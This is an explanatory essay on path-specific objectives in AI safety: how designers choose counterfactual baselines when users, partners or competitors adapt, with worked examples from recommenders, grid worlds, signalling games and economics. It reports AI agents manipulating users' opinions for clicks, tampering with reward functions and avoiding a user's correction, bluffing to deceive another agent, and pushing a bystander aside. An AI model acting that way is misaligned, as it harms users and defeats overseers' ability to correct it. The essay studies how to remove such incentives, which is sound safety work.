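# Choosing the counterfactual baseline for a path-specific objective when other agents adapt

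## What a path-specific objective is, and why other agents complicate it

A path-specific objective scores an artificial agent on only some of the consequences of its actions. The designer maps the causal paths from an action to the reward, excludes some of them, and scores each action as though it had no effect through the excluded paths. The idea comes from causal inference, where researchers wanted to separate a drug's own effects from the effects of what patients do because they are taking it. In AI safety, it is used more narrowly to remove an agent's incentive to influence something it should leave alone, most often a person's beliefs or preferences.

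The usual illustration is a recommender system, a program that picks posts, songs or videos for a user and earns a reward for each click. It can get more clicks by learning what the user likes and serving it, or by shifting the user's tastes towards material that draws clicks more reliably. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes designers who want posts that suit each user's interests but no polarising content that makes the user click more predictably, a difference that a count of clicks does not capture.

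There is some evidence that feeds move opinions, though it differs by platform. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised their engagement and moved their political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier research that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effect. Neither result shows that an algorithm moved opinions in order to get clicks. The formal work concerns this incentive to influence opinions, which an algorithm can lack even if it does influence them.

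### Finding the incentive on a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Some nodes are the agent's decisions, some are its rewards, and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it chooses. Each node that isn't a decision has a function that determines its value from the nodes pointing to it and a noise term, which represents everything the diagram leaves out. The agent's policy is a rule that determines what it does from what it observes. Together, the policy and the noise values determine the value of every node. We can then compute a counterfactual by keeping the noise values the same, changing the decision, and running the functions again.

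In the recommender's diagram, one arrow goes from posts to clicks, since people click on some posts more than others. Another goes from posts to the user's later opinions, and a third goes from those opinions to clicks. The user's original opinions affect both their later opinions and the model of the user that the recommender uses to choose posts.

An agent has a control incentive on a variable (in full, an instrumental control incentive) if it can gain reward by influencing that variable through its actions. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to a reward. The path from posts to opinions to clicks is an example. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads from the posts back to them, so the recommender has no control incentive on them,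 even though changing them would increase its reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) requires that the agent be able to influence the variable, because earlier definitions did not and therefore implied that a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. The paper gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer can affect attendance, and through it test results, but cannot affect illness among the students, which also influences attendance.

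Saying that a diagram "admits" an incentive is weaker than saying that the agent "has" it, because the test uses only the arrows. A path means that some set of functions compatible with the diagram would produce the incentive, but the real functions may not. If there is no path, no compatible functions can produce it, so designers who worry about an incentive try to remove a path. *MONA* (2025) applies the test to a training method that scores each step of an agent's work only by that step's reward and an overseer's approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which trains on the sum of its rewards over time, has a control incentive on every later state of its environment. Under the *MONA* method, the agent has one only on the current step's state and rewards.

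Many control incentives are harmless, and some are necessary. A recommender with no incentive to affect clicks would be useless. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) focus on delicate state, their term for a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Their main candidate is a person's political beliefs. A reward for these may be hard to write because no ranking of political beliefs is ethically acceptable, or because the designers do not trust themselves to write an acceptable one. In other cases, the law may forbid anyone to try to influence the state, as with the market price of an asset. The state may also be the reward mechanism itself, in which case changing it can disable the penalty for changing it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose removing the agent's incentive to control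 such a state instead of searching for the right reward for it.

### Scoring an action under a borrowed state

Clicks still depend on opinions after we cut the arrow from posts to opinions, so we must give opinions some value to compute a score. The standard way to choose that value comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001).

Pearl starts with a reference setting and a new setting of a cause, and a choice of which arrows may carry the change. Each function in the model then uses the values the new setting produces for inputs on permitted arrows, and the values the reference setting would have produced for its other inputs. The path-specific effect is the total change in the outcome when the cause moves from the reference setting to the new one in this altered model. The same variable can therefore appear in the calculation with two different values. In Pearl's example, the permitted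 path runs from X through Z and W to Y, but Z also has an arrow directly to Y. The function for W uses the new value of Z, while the function for Y uses the reference value.

To see how this affects the recommender, suppose it chooses between posts about the user's hobby and posts that provoke outrage, and that the user may be calm or agitated. The invented figures below are clicks per hundred posts.

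| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Hobby posts | 30 | 10 |
| Outrage posts | 20 | 60 |

Hobby posts leave the user calm and get 30 clicks, while outrage posts agitate the user and get 60, so a recommender that maximises clicks shows outrage posts. Now suppose the user's mood is the delicate state. Suppose also that the default action, which the recommender is imagined to take in the counterfactual, is to show the newest posts first, and that this leaves the user calm. With the user's mood held at calm, hobby posts score 30 and outrage posts score 20. The path-specific objective therefore favours hobby posts, although nobody penalised agitation or had to say how bad it is.

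The number 20 answers a question with one hypothetical inside another. How many clicks would outrage posts get from a user in the mood that the user would have had if the recommender had shown the newest posts first? No real user supplies this number, since a user who sees the outrage posts becomes agitated. Statisticians call it a nested counterfactual. Write a for the action under evaluation, ā for the default action, Z(ā) for the delicate state that would follow the default action, and U for the reward. The nested counterfactual is then

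U(a, Z(ā)).

The inner part, Z(ā), is the imputed value, meaning the value assigned to the delicate state when the objective is computed. The outer argument, a, affects everything else. With the noise ε written out, the expression becomes U(a, Z(ā, ε), ε). The same ε appears in both places so that the reward and the mood belong to the same user on the same day.

Farquhar and colleagues define the path-specific objective as the path-specific effect of a relative to ā, which for a cut of this kind is

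U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)).

The subtracted term is the reward under the default action. It is the same for every candidate a, so the default affects which action scores best only through Z(ā). When the agent acts many times, the designer also assumes a policy for its later actions and cuts every arrow into the delicate state from the present action onwards, including those that pass through other parts of the environment. Scoring an action then takes two runs of the model. The first follows the default and records the delicate state at each step. The second follows the action being evaluated, but replaces the delicate state at each step with the recorded value.

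The control incentive also involves a nested counterfactual, which is easy to confuse with the one in the path-specific objective because the two are nearly mirror images. To test whether a recommender has an incentive to control mood, we change the posts only along the path through mood. If the user sees hobby posts but has the mood that outrage posts would have produced, the table gives 10 clicks instead of 30, so the recommender does have that incentive. The path-specific objective instead changes the posts along every path except the one through mood.

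Farquhar and colleagues require that the imputed value not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action. Otherwise, there would again be a path from action through delicate state to reward, and the agent would again have an incentive to control that state. Within that condition, the designer may simulate a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how the state drifts, or freeze it. They caution that an agent with no incentive to control mood may still change it as a by-product of something else, so the method is safe only where such by-products are unlikely to do harm, a property they call stability.

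### What it means for the other agent to adapt

So far, the delicate state could have been something as simple as a thermostat. The difficulty begins when it is the behaviour of another agent that responds, such as a user, a competitor or another program. Pearl gives the example of a firm that is deciding whether to conceal a decision from a competitor, and so needs to know the decision's effect without the competitor's reaction. This counterfactual has a clear meaning because concealment would bring it about. The competitor wouldn't know about the decision, so it would carry on as before. With a path-specific objective, the other agent sees and reacts to the behaviour of the scored agent (the one the objective evaluates), but the score is calculated as if it had not reacted.

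Pearl's construction changes the inputs to the functions but holds the functions themselves fixed. This is reasonable for a drug and a headache, but it creates a deeper problem when one of the functions describes how another agent responds. That function may itself result from how the scored agent behaves, in which case holding it fixed is a substantive assumption about the other agent. "Other agents adapt" can mean at least three things, and the assumption is much less plausible under some of them than under others.

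In the mildest case, the other agent acts differently within an episode while following an unchanged rule. A user who clicks on cookery posts and skips football will click more on a day with more cookery. Only the input has changed, so Pearl's construction still works, because we can feed the default posts into the user's existing rule and compute the user's response.

"Adapt" can also mean learning across episodes, as when what people see this month changes what they like next month. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term auto-induced distributional shift for cases where an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, for instance because the content it displays changes users' preferences or drives some users away. The program can also be the learner. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*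 (2026) examines what happens when a campaign temporarily pushes one category of content into a recommender's feed. Before the campaign, the recommender seldom shows the category, so it gets little behavioural data on whether users like it. The campaign generates that data, the recommender updates, and the feed stays different after the campaign ends. Anyone asking what the recommender "would have done" without the campaign must therefore specify a point in its training.

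The most troublesome meaning is that the other agent chooses a new rule when it finds out that the scored agent's policy has changed, without needing any new experience. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for this with 750 people and a music player they built. They varied what participants believed about the recommendation algorithm while controlling the songs the player recommended. Participants who heard that the algorithm mainly attended to "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who heard that it mainly attended to listening time. In the survey afterwards, nearly half reported behaving strategically on real platforms, some by ignoring songs they enjoy so as not to receive too many like them. In Cen and colleagues' model, a user's response depends on both the song and the algorithm the user believes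 is in use. This was a laboratory study with light nudges, and it sets learning aside by treating each user's belief as fixed. But it is direct evidence that a designer can't assume users will respond to a new recommender policy in the same way as they did to the old one.

Real users will both follow fixed rules and choose new ones. In Mollabagher's *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their preferences from drifting. A user who decided long ago to skip every fifth video is following a fixed rule, while a user who starts skipping more after reading that the platform has become pushier has chosen a new rule. The two users may look alike in a day's clicks.

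*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the distinction between keeping a rule and choosing a new one. Its causal games are causal influence diagrams with several agents, each choosing a policy for its own rewards. The paper adds a node for the rule behind each decision, with arrows showing which rules depend on which others. A post-policy intervention changes a decision after every agent has fixed a rule, so the other agents respond by the rules they already have. A pre-policy intervention changes the decision before they choose their rules, so they may choose differently.

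Their running example shows how much this can matter. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only the worker's education and decides whether to hire. Getting the job raises the worker's payoff by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard one. The game has several Nash equilibria, meaning sets of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In one of them, every worker goes to university and the firm hires only graduates.

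Now suppose a coin toss decides who goes to university. If the firm does not know, it still hires only graduates, and the worker can expect 3.5 after university and nothing otherwise, or 1.75 on average. If the firm knows before it fixes its rule, it can no longer infer anything about the worker from a degree. Hiring everyone then earns it 0.5 on average while rejecting everyone loses it 0.5, so it hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. The worker's imagined behaviour is the same coin toss in both calculations. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to mixed cases in which some agents see the change in time to adapt and others do not, which is probably normal on a platform with millions of users.

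For the recommender, the three meanings give three values of Z(ā) for the same default, such as "show the newest posts first". If users keep their rule, the imputed state is how today's users would react to a chronological page. If they learn, it is the state of users whose tastes have developed over months of using such a page. If they choose a new rule, it is the state of users who know that their clicks no longer shape the feed, and who may click on guilty pleasures they used to avoid. The definition of the path-specific objective does not determine which of the three to use.

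### When the imputed value changes the choice

The choice of imputed response does not matter when the reward is a sum, f(a) + g(z), where f depends only on the agent's action a and g only on the other agent's response z. Once the objective replaces z with an imputed value, g(z) adds the same amount to every action's score, so the best action is the one with the largest f(a), whatever value the designer imputes. Pearl makes the corresponding observation about measurement. In linear systems, the direct effect of a cause is the same whatever values the intermediate variables are held at, but in nonlinear systems those values generally matter, and the analyst has to choose them with the intended policy in mind.

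His medical example shows how much it can matter. A drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and is someone for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if we hold the aspirin at what this patient would have taken without the drug, which is none, but it works if we hold the aspirin at an ordinary dose. *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (2023) criticizes Pearl's measure of indirect effects for a similar dependence. Pearl had proposed the measure for predicting whom an employer would hire if the law forbade questions about gender. According to the paper, the answer varies with the gender chosen as the reference level, so the measure does not really switch the direct path off.

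The baseline can change which of two actions is better if, and only if, the difference between their rewards changes sign across the other agent's possible responses. This requires the action and the response to interact in the reward, but interaction alone is not sufficient. When the reward is f(a) multiplied by a positive g(z), the two interact but the ranking does not change. In the table of clicks, hobby posts lead by 10 with a calm user and trail by 50 with an agitated one, so a default that left users agitated would have put outrage posts back in first place. For an agent that acts repeatedly, the condition applies to the whole stream of reward. Even if the reward at each step is a sum of one term for the action and one for the response, the baseline can still matter, because the other agent's response can alter which later rewards an action leads to.

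In a case with two agents, suppose the scored agent can choose a joint plan, which earns 4 if its partner stays and 0 if the partner leaves, or a solo plan, which earns 3 either way. The joint plan earns 1 more than the solo plan if the partner stays and 3 less if the partner leaves, so the better plan depends on whether the partner stays. Let p be the imputed chance that the partner stays. The joint plan then scores 4p and the solo plan scores 3, so the joint plan is better only if p exceeds 3/4.

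In this invented example, the default policy is to work alone. A partner who keeps its present rule might stay with a chance of 0.9 after seeing the scored agent work alone for a day, which gives the joint plan a score of 3.6. After months of this, the partner has learned that staying brings it little, so the chance drops to 0.7 and the score to 2.8. A partner who knew from the start that the scored agent would always work alone might stay with a chance of only 0.2, for a score of 0.8. The default policy, the rewards and the partner are the same in all three cases, but the scored agent picks the joint plan only in the first. By the objective's own measure, the agent loses at most 1 if the assumed chance is too low, but can lose 3 if it is too high.

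The probability p is the chance that the partner would stay under the default policy, not a forecast of whether the partner will stay under the joint plan. The cut is there to keep the joint plan's effect on the partner out of the calculation. If proposing the joint plan drives the partner away, an agent with p at 0.9 will still score the plan at 3.6, choose it, and collect nothing.

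## Holding the other agents fixed, by state or by policy

A designer can decide what the partner would have done without predicting how it would choose a new rule. A recorded-state baseline uses an observation of the partner at some moment as the imputed value. A held-policy baseline uses the partner's computed response to the default policy under the rule it already follows. Both are relatively easy to compute, and neither requires a model of what the partner wants or how well it reasons. The scored agent also can't shift either baseline with the action under evaluation.

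### Three ways to fill in the missing value

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to choose the imputed value. In the table below, t is when the agent chooses, z_t is the delicate state then, and s_t is the rest of the environment, which the agent may influence freely. The designer needs a value z̄ for the delicate state n steps later.

| Baseline | Imputed value | What the designer needs |
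|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | z̄ = z_t | A record of the delicate state, and reason to expect little change |
| State baseline | z̄ drawn from p̂(z_{t+n} given z_t, s_t) | A rule p̂ for how the delicate state tends to drift |
| Policy baseline | z̄ drawn from p_π̄(z_{t+n} given z_t, s_t) | A trusted default policy π̄ and a simulator of the whole system |

In a music service, for example, the delicate state could be a listener's taste. With a fixed state, the service scores next month's playlists as if the listener's taste will stay as it is today. With a state baseline, it assumes that taste drifts in some pattern, such as people growing slightly fonder of what they already like best. With a policy baseline, it simulates a month in which a default policy picks the songs, perhaps at random, and uses the resulting taste.

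Farquhar and colleagues call the policy baseline the most principled of the three. The path-specific effect is defined by the delicate state that would have followed the default action, and the policy baseline computes that state if the simulator is good enough. The other two, a rule of drift and a fixed state, are substitutes. Averaging a policy baseline over everything the default policy might do yields a rule of drift, and a fixed state is a rule of drift in which the state never changes. A state baseline therefore amounts to a policy baseline with an unstated default. In a simulated recommender, all three reduced the change in users' preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline marginally ahead, and none added more than 15% to the training time.

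The table does not cover other agents. A policy baseline relies on a simulator, whose transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the scored agent's action. The behaviour of any other people or programs in the environment is part of that function, so they follow the same decision rules when the designer swaps in the default policy. An ordinary simulator therefore implements what Hammond and colleagues call a post-policy intervention, even if the designer never chose it.

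The listener can still learn during the simulated month if the simulated state includes what they remember, but they can't choose a new rule when they hear about the new policy.

### Why hold the others fixed?

An imputed value that doesn't depend on the action under evaluation removes the control incentive even if the value is wrong. Suppose a designer records an agitated user as calm. The recommender will choose worse posts for that user, but it still can't raise its score by changing the user's mood. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their estimates will sometimes be inaccurate but point out that the incentive disappears regardless. If a designer instead penalises manipulation directly, an agent may be able to exploit any error in the penalty.

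The designer also doesn't need a theory of how rational the other agent is. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways for an agent to learn what its user wants from the user's corrections. One treats each correction as evidence about the user's true goal. The designer must then specify how likely a user with a given goal is to make a given correction, for instance by assuming that users pursue their goals more or less rationally. The agent can't learn this from data, which never include the true goal, and the assumption no longer holds if the agent has tampered with the corrections.

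The alternative in the same paper is a held-policy baseline, in which the agent predicts what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a safe default policy, and optimises that function. To do this, the agent only needs to know how the user responds to events, which it can learn by observation. The prediction is sound if the user responds the same way in the imagined world as in the real one.

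Both baselines also have the advantage of starting from the present. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) distinguishes how a user's preferences would develop if the platform switched to another policy today from what they would be now if the platform had used that policy from the beginning. The paper's model, trained on past interactions, can estimate the first but can't readily estimate the second, because every user in the data has already been through the old policy. All three baselines in the table take the current state z_t as given and look forward, so they need only the first, easier estimate. The drawback is that they treat whatever the agent has already done to the user as part of the starting point.

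### Recording the other agent's state

Everitt and colleagues propose a recorded-state baseline for their recommender. The designers train a separate model of the user's preferences and then freeze it. The recommender's reward is the number of clicks the frozen model predicts, not the number the user makes. The recommender still has an incentive to choose better posts, because they raise the prediction, but changing the user's opinions does not affect the prediction.

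The frozen model has to predict what the original user would click. A model trained on long browsing sessions could learn that people who have just read ten angry posts tend to click on an eleventh, and the recommender would then get credit for the mood the first ten produced. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

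Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study the same method for an agent's own reward function. In a small grid world, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but they mistakenly installed a reward function that rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip the sign of either reward on certain squares, and an ordinary reinforcement learner uses them to make both rewards positive and then collects everything. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent scores every future state with the reward function installed at the moment of choice, so it no longer gains by changing a later function to give higher rewards.

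The agent's next action depends on how it plans. An agent that foresees its own future choices can work out that it will stop gathering rocks once the user corrects it. Its current reward function scores that as a loss, so the agent avoids the user. On the diagram, a path still runs from the first action to the next reward function, then to the next action, and then to states that the current function scores. An agent that plans as if it will always optimise the current function has no such path. It doesn't avoid the user or flip any signs, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

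Freezing a state in one part of the calculation is therefore not enough if the state also affects the score by another route. For example, a recommender might use a frozen model to predict the clicks on each post, while the user's real mood determines how long the session lasts. Longer sessions mean more posts and more predicted clicks, so the recommender would still have an incentive to influence mood. To remove that incentive, the designer has to use the recorded mood everywhere mood enters the calculation.

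Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also have to assume that the reward function is private, meaning that nothing else in the environment reacts to it. If other agents can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a recorded-state baseline in a toy environment where an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route. The agent can push the person into the river and arrive in time, or take the long route and arrive after the ice cream has melted. The person's position is the delicate state.

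| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Reward 0 |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path throughout. Under that assumption the short way leads nowhere, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. The loss of 9 is deliberate, because the reward function leaves out something the designers care about. To check the result, Farquhar and colleagues also computed a corrected reward that includes a penalty of 11 for barging. Designers could not normally write down such a penalty for a delicate state. Under the corrected reward, the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets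 1.

However, the objective doesn't penalize barging. It treats the push as having no effect, so barging and then taking the long way also scores 1 on these payoffs. The agent will prefer to set off straight away only if delay lowers its score, for example through a discount on later rewards.

The experimenters then gave the agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident. After an accident, the agent took the short way, because the state was recorded at the moment of choice, when the person was already in the river. This agent averaged 1.43 in ordinary reward and 0.9 in corrected reward.

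If the record came from the start of the episode instead, the agent would still treat the person as standing on the path, even after an accident. It would take the long way and finish with a corrected reward of −10 instead of −1, although the person would be in the river either way. Farquhar and colleagues think designers often want the flexible behaviour, but if the agent's accidents can change the record, its earlier conduct can also contaminate it.

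The only thing the person does in this environment is fall in. Suppose instead that they were about to walk on, and that the ice cream could last through a short wait. A recorded-state baseline keeps them on the path for the whole plan, so the agent takes the long way unnecessarily. With a held-policy baseline and a default of waiting, the person walks on in the simulation, so the agent waits and then takes the short way. A recorded-state baseline is therefore better suited to a thermostat or a bystander than to anyone who is likely to act.

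Recorded preferences can do more damage than a recorded position. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines objectives that score everything by a person's initial preferences. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them all the time if he became a believer. If the system records Bob's preferences while he is a believer, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him again if he loses interest. Recording his preferences again later may not help, because he would still be a believer.

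In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. An assistant that acts on his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and remain one, even though by then he rates each further step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that scoring by initial preferences can create incentives to influence people. Their disagreement with the claim that it removes the control incentive is mostly about definitions. They say an incentive for influence exists whenever every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system did nothing. A control incentive exists only if the agent gains reward through that change. Derek's assistant gains reward from his writing poetry, and his change of heart is a by-product. Derek's preferences are not stable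 in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, so removing the control incentive doesn't protect them.

A held-policy baseline does better for Bob. In this model, he stops being a believer as soon as the system stops showing him conspiracy theories. If the default is to do nothing, the objective uses the preferences of a Bob who doesn't want conspiracy theories from the next step onwards. Carroll and colleagues discuss this kind of objective under the name "natural shifts reward" and put Farquhar and colleagues' proposal in that category. A held-policy baseline doesn't help Derek, because he would go on longing to be a poet if left alone, so his imputed preferences are the same as his recorded ones.

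### Letting the other agent respond by its existing rule

Holding an agent's policy fixed still lets it respond to changes in the world, unlike holding it to its recorded behavior. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) consider an AI system that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can overrule it. They ask how much of the effect of a different suggestion would have come through the clinician.

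One natural path-specific calculation gives the wrong answer when the clinician ignores the suggestions and takes over whenever the patient's condition is critical. A different first treatment might make the patient critical and so bring the clinician in. But the calculation cuts the arrow from the treatment to the patient's next condition, so the clinician sees the same condition under either treatment and the effect always comes out as zero.

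Triantafyllou and colleagues instead hold the clinician's policy fixed and simulate what the clinician would have done if the other treatment had gone ahead and changed the patient's condition. They want to measure influence through another agent, which a path-specific objective is meant to exclude. A held-policy baseline still needs the same kind of simulation.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, applied a held policy to a game between two agents. Their algorithm starts from a causal game, a criterion for which arrows are unsafe, a fixed policy for every agent except the one in training, and a "natural distribution" for any variable that will lose an input. It then has three steps:

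1. Remove the unsafe arrows from the diagram.
2. Fill in the other agents' fixed policies, and use the natural distributions for the variables that have lost an input.
3. Train the scored agent in the altered game.

They tested this on a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and the target can't see which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target observes this before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

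In the Nash equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues use, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. They keep the target's policy fixed at this rule. An honest signaller, which retreats when weak, can then expect

0.9 × (1 + 2) + 0.1 × (1 + 0) = 2.8,

while one that always defends can expect

0.9 × (1 + 2) + 0.1 × (0 + 2) = 2.9.

An ordinary learner therefore bluffs when it is weak, for an average gain of 0.1. The algorithm removes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's decision, so the signaller's only incentive is the reward of 1 for the action that suits its type. In the experiment, it learned the honest policy, as did an agent trained with shielding, a method that rejects policies that fail a test for deception.

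This shows that cutting the arrow works, but not which baseline to use, because the signaller's reward adds a term for its own action to a term for the target's decision. If the imputed chance of attack is q, the honest policy scores 1 + 2(1 − q) and the bluff scores 0.9 + 2(1 − q), so the honest policy scores 0.1 higher whatever the baseline.

The assumption of a fixed rule is also unusually easy to justify in this game. Attacking only those who retreat is a best reply both to a signaller that always defends and to an honest one, so a target that reconsidered its policy would have no reason to change it. Sahbane and colleagues argue similarly that the target does best to keep believing the signal, because chances to profit from deception are rare in their games. They acknowledge that fixing one agent's policy is a simplifying assumption, as is limiting the games to a single time step.

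A small change to the payoffs would make the game a real test. Suppose that a weak signaller that retreats gains 1 if it is attacked and loses 1 if it is not, and that defending earns it nothing beyond the 2 for being left alone. Retreating then scores 2q − 1 more than defending, so a weak signaller retreats only if q is above 1/2. An honest default gives q = 0.1, since the target attacks the one signaller in ten that retreats. The path-specific agent would then defend when weak and mislead the target, even though misleading the target would add nothing to its score.

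### When the rule is out of date

Two agents walk towards each other down a corridor with two lanes. Each earns 1 if they pass in different lanes and −10 if they meet in the same one. They pass safely if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema et al., 2020) uses walking on the right as its standard example of a convention, because neither side is better in itself and each person prefers the usual side as long as others use it too.

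Suppose the designer of one agent saw the other always keep right and built that rule into the baseline. The other agent has since learned to keep left, perhaps from meeting different people. The objective still gives 1 for keeping right and −10 for keeping left. In the real corridor, keeping right now causes a collision, for −10, and keeping left would have earned 1. Collisions don't correct the agent, because the objective keeps computing the score from the old rule. An ordinary learner, trained on the reward it receives, would have learned to keep left after a few collisions.

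The designer could allow for the chance that the rule has changed. If q is the chance that the other agent still keeps right, then keeping right scores 11q − 10 on average and keeping left scores 1 − 11q, so keeping right is better when q is above 1/2. If the agent can also stop and let the other pass, for a score of 0, keeping right is worthwhile only when q is above 10/11, or about 0.91. A designer who is only 90% sure that the rule still holds should have the agent stop.

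A better remedy is for the designer to watch the other agent, estimate its rule again between episodes, and hold the new version fixed during the next one. The estimate may not have to be perfect. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated six agents that move through a network and try to spread out evenly by the end. The agents share a rule but sometimes act at random, with probabilities from 5% for the first agent to 30% for the last. When the researchers recomputed the effects with wrong guesses for these probabilities, errors of up to five percentage points still gave reasonably good estimates. But their test varied only how often the agents depart from a known rule, whereas in the corridor the rule itself has changed.

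*CooT* (2025) gives some idea of how quickly an agent can recover from a larger change. Its agent adapts to unfamiliar partners by drawing on recent episodes with them. The researchers tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. After a few episodes with one partner, they switched the agent without warning to another with a different quirk, such as an aversion to standing still or to picking up dishes. The agent needed 3.67 episodes on average, and at most six, to reach the score it normally gets with the new partner. A lag of that length matters little in a simulated kitchen, but in the corridor, four collisions would subtract 40 from the agent's total, and it would need 40 successful passes to make up for them.

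Re-estimating the rule also weakens the original argument for holding it fixed. The scored agent still can't change the imputed value within an episode, but it may be able to across episodes, because the new estimate comes from behaviour it helped shape. Suppose that keeping left is a shortcut for the scored agent, and a successful pass there earns it 3 instead of 1. If the old rule is permanently fixed, the agent gains nothing by going left. If the designer keeps updating the rule, and the agent's objective covers many episodes, the agent could keep going left until the other gives way. If that took four collisions, the agent would be 44 behind what it would have earned by keeping right, and at 2 extra per pass it would catch up after 22 passes.

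*ConventionPlay* (2026) trains agents to do something similar on purpose. An agent departs from its partner's current convention to find out whether the partner will move to a more valuable one. The agent does better with partners that adapt and only slightly worse with partners that don't. This behavior is useful when the two share a goal, but a designer who chose a path-specific objective to stop the agent from influencing its partner would want to prevent it.

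Even a frequently updated estimate of the other agent's policy can give the wrong baseline, because it describes how that agent responds to the scored agent's recent behaviour, while the counterfactual is about the default policy. Suppose the other agent keeps left only because the scored agent has been keeping left. An up-to-date estimate will correctly predict that the other agent keeps left tomorrow, but if the scored agent had followed a default of keeping right all along, the other agent would be keeping right too.

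## Letting the other agents readjust to the default policy

In the corridor, the other agent chooses its rule in response to the scored agent's policy, and a readjusted baseline accounts for this. The designer assumes that the scored agent follows the default policy, works out which rule the other agent would choose in response, and imputes the behaviour that rule produces. If the default is to keep right, the other agent's best reply is also to keep right, so the designer imputes keeping right.

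### Lucas's argument against the old rule

Economists ran into the same problem with statistical models of the economy, which governments used to predict, for instance, how far unemployment would fall if they let inflation rise. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such models could not compare policies, however well they forecast the next few quarters. The models had the form

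y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t),

where y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is chance, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, an economist put in new values of x and kept the old θ.

Lucas pointed out that θ summarises the decisions of households and companies, and that their best decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. If λ stands for the government's policy rule, the equation should contain θ(λ) instead of θ. A new policy rule then affects the economy both through x and by changing the rules that households and companies follow. A held-policy baseline includes only the effect through x.

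One of his examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how much such credits increase investment, using a method that treated every credit as permanent. But a government that wants to stimulate a weak economy offers the credit for a limited time, so that companies will hurry. A company that expects the credit to vanish next year has a reason to buy now that it would not have under a permanent credit. In Lucas's model, the true effect of switching the credit on, divided by the effect of a permanent one, is

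[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] / (r + δ).

r is the cost of capital and δ is the share of equipment that wears out each year. q is the chance of a credit next year if there is none this year, and p is the chance that a credit in place this year continues next year. Lucas took r as 0.14 and δ as 0.15. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year, q is 1/5 and p is 0, so the ratio is 1.31/0.29, or about 4.5. He thought a more realistic delay between decision and purchase would lower the ratio somewhat, but the old rule would still be badly wrong.

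Some policy changes have an immediate effect, so Lucas rejected the argument that people adapt slowly enough for the old rule to work for a while. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households that know it is temporary will keep up their spending, and the share of disposable income they spend will jump at once.

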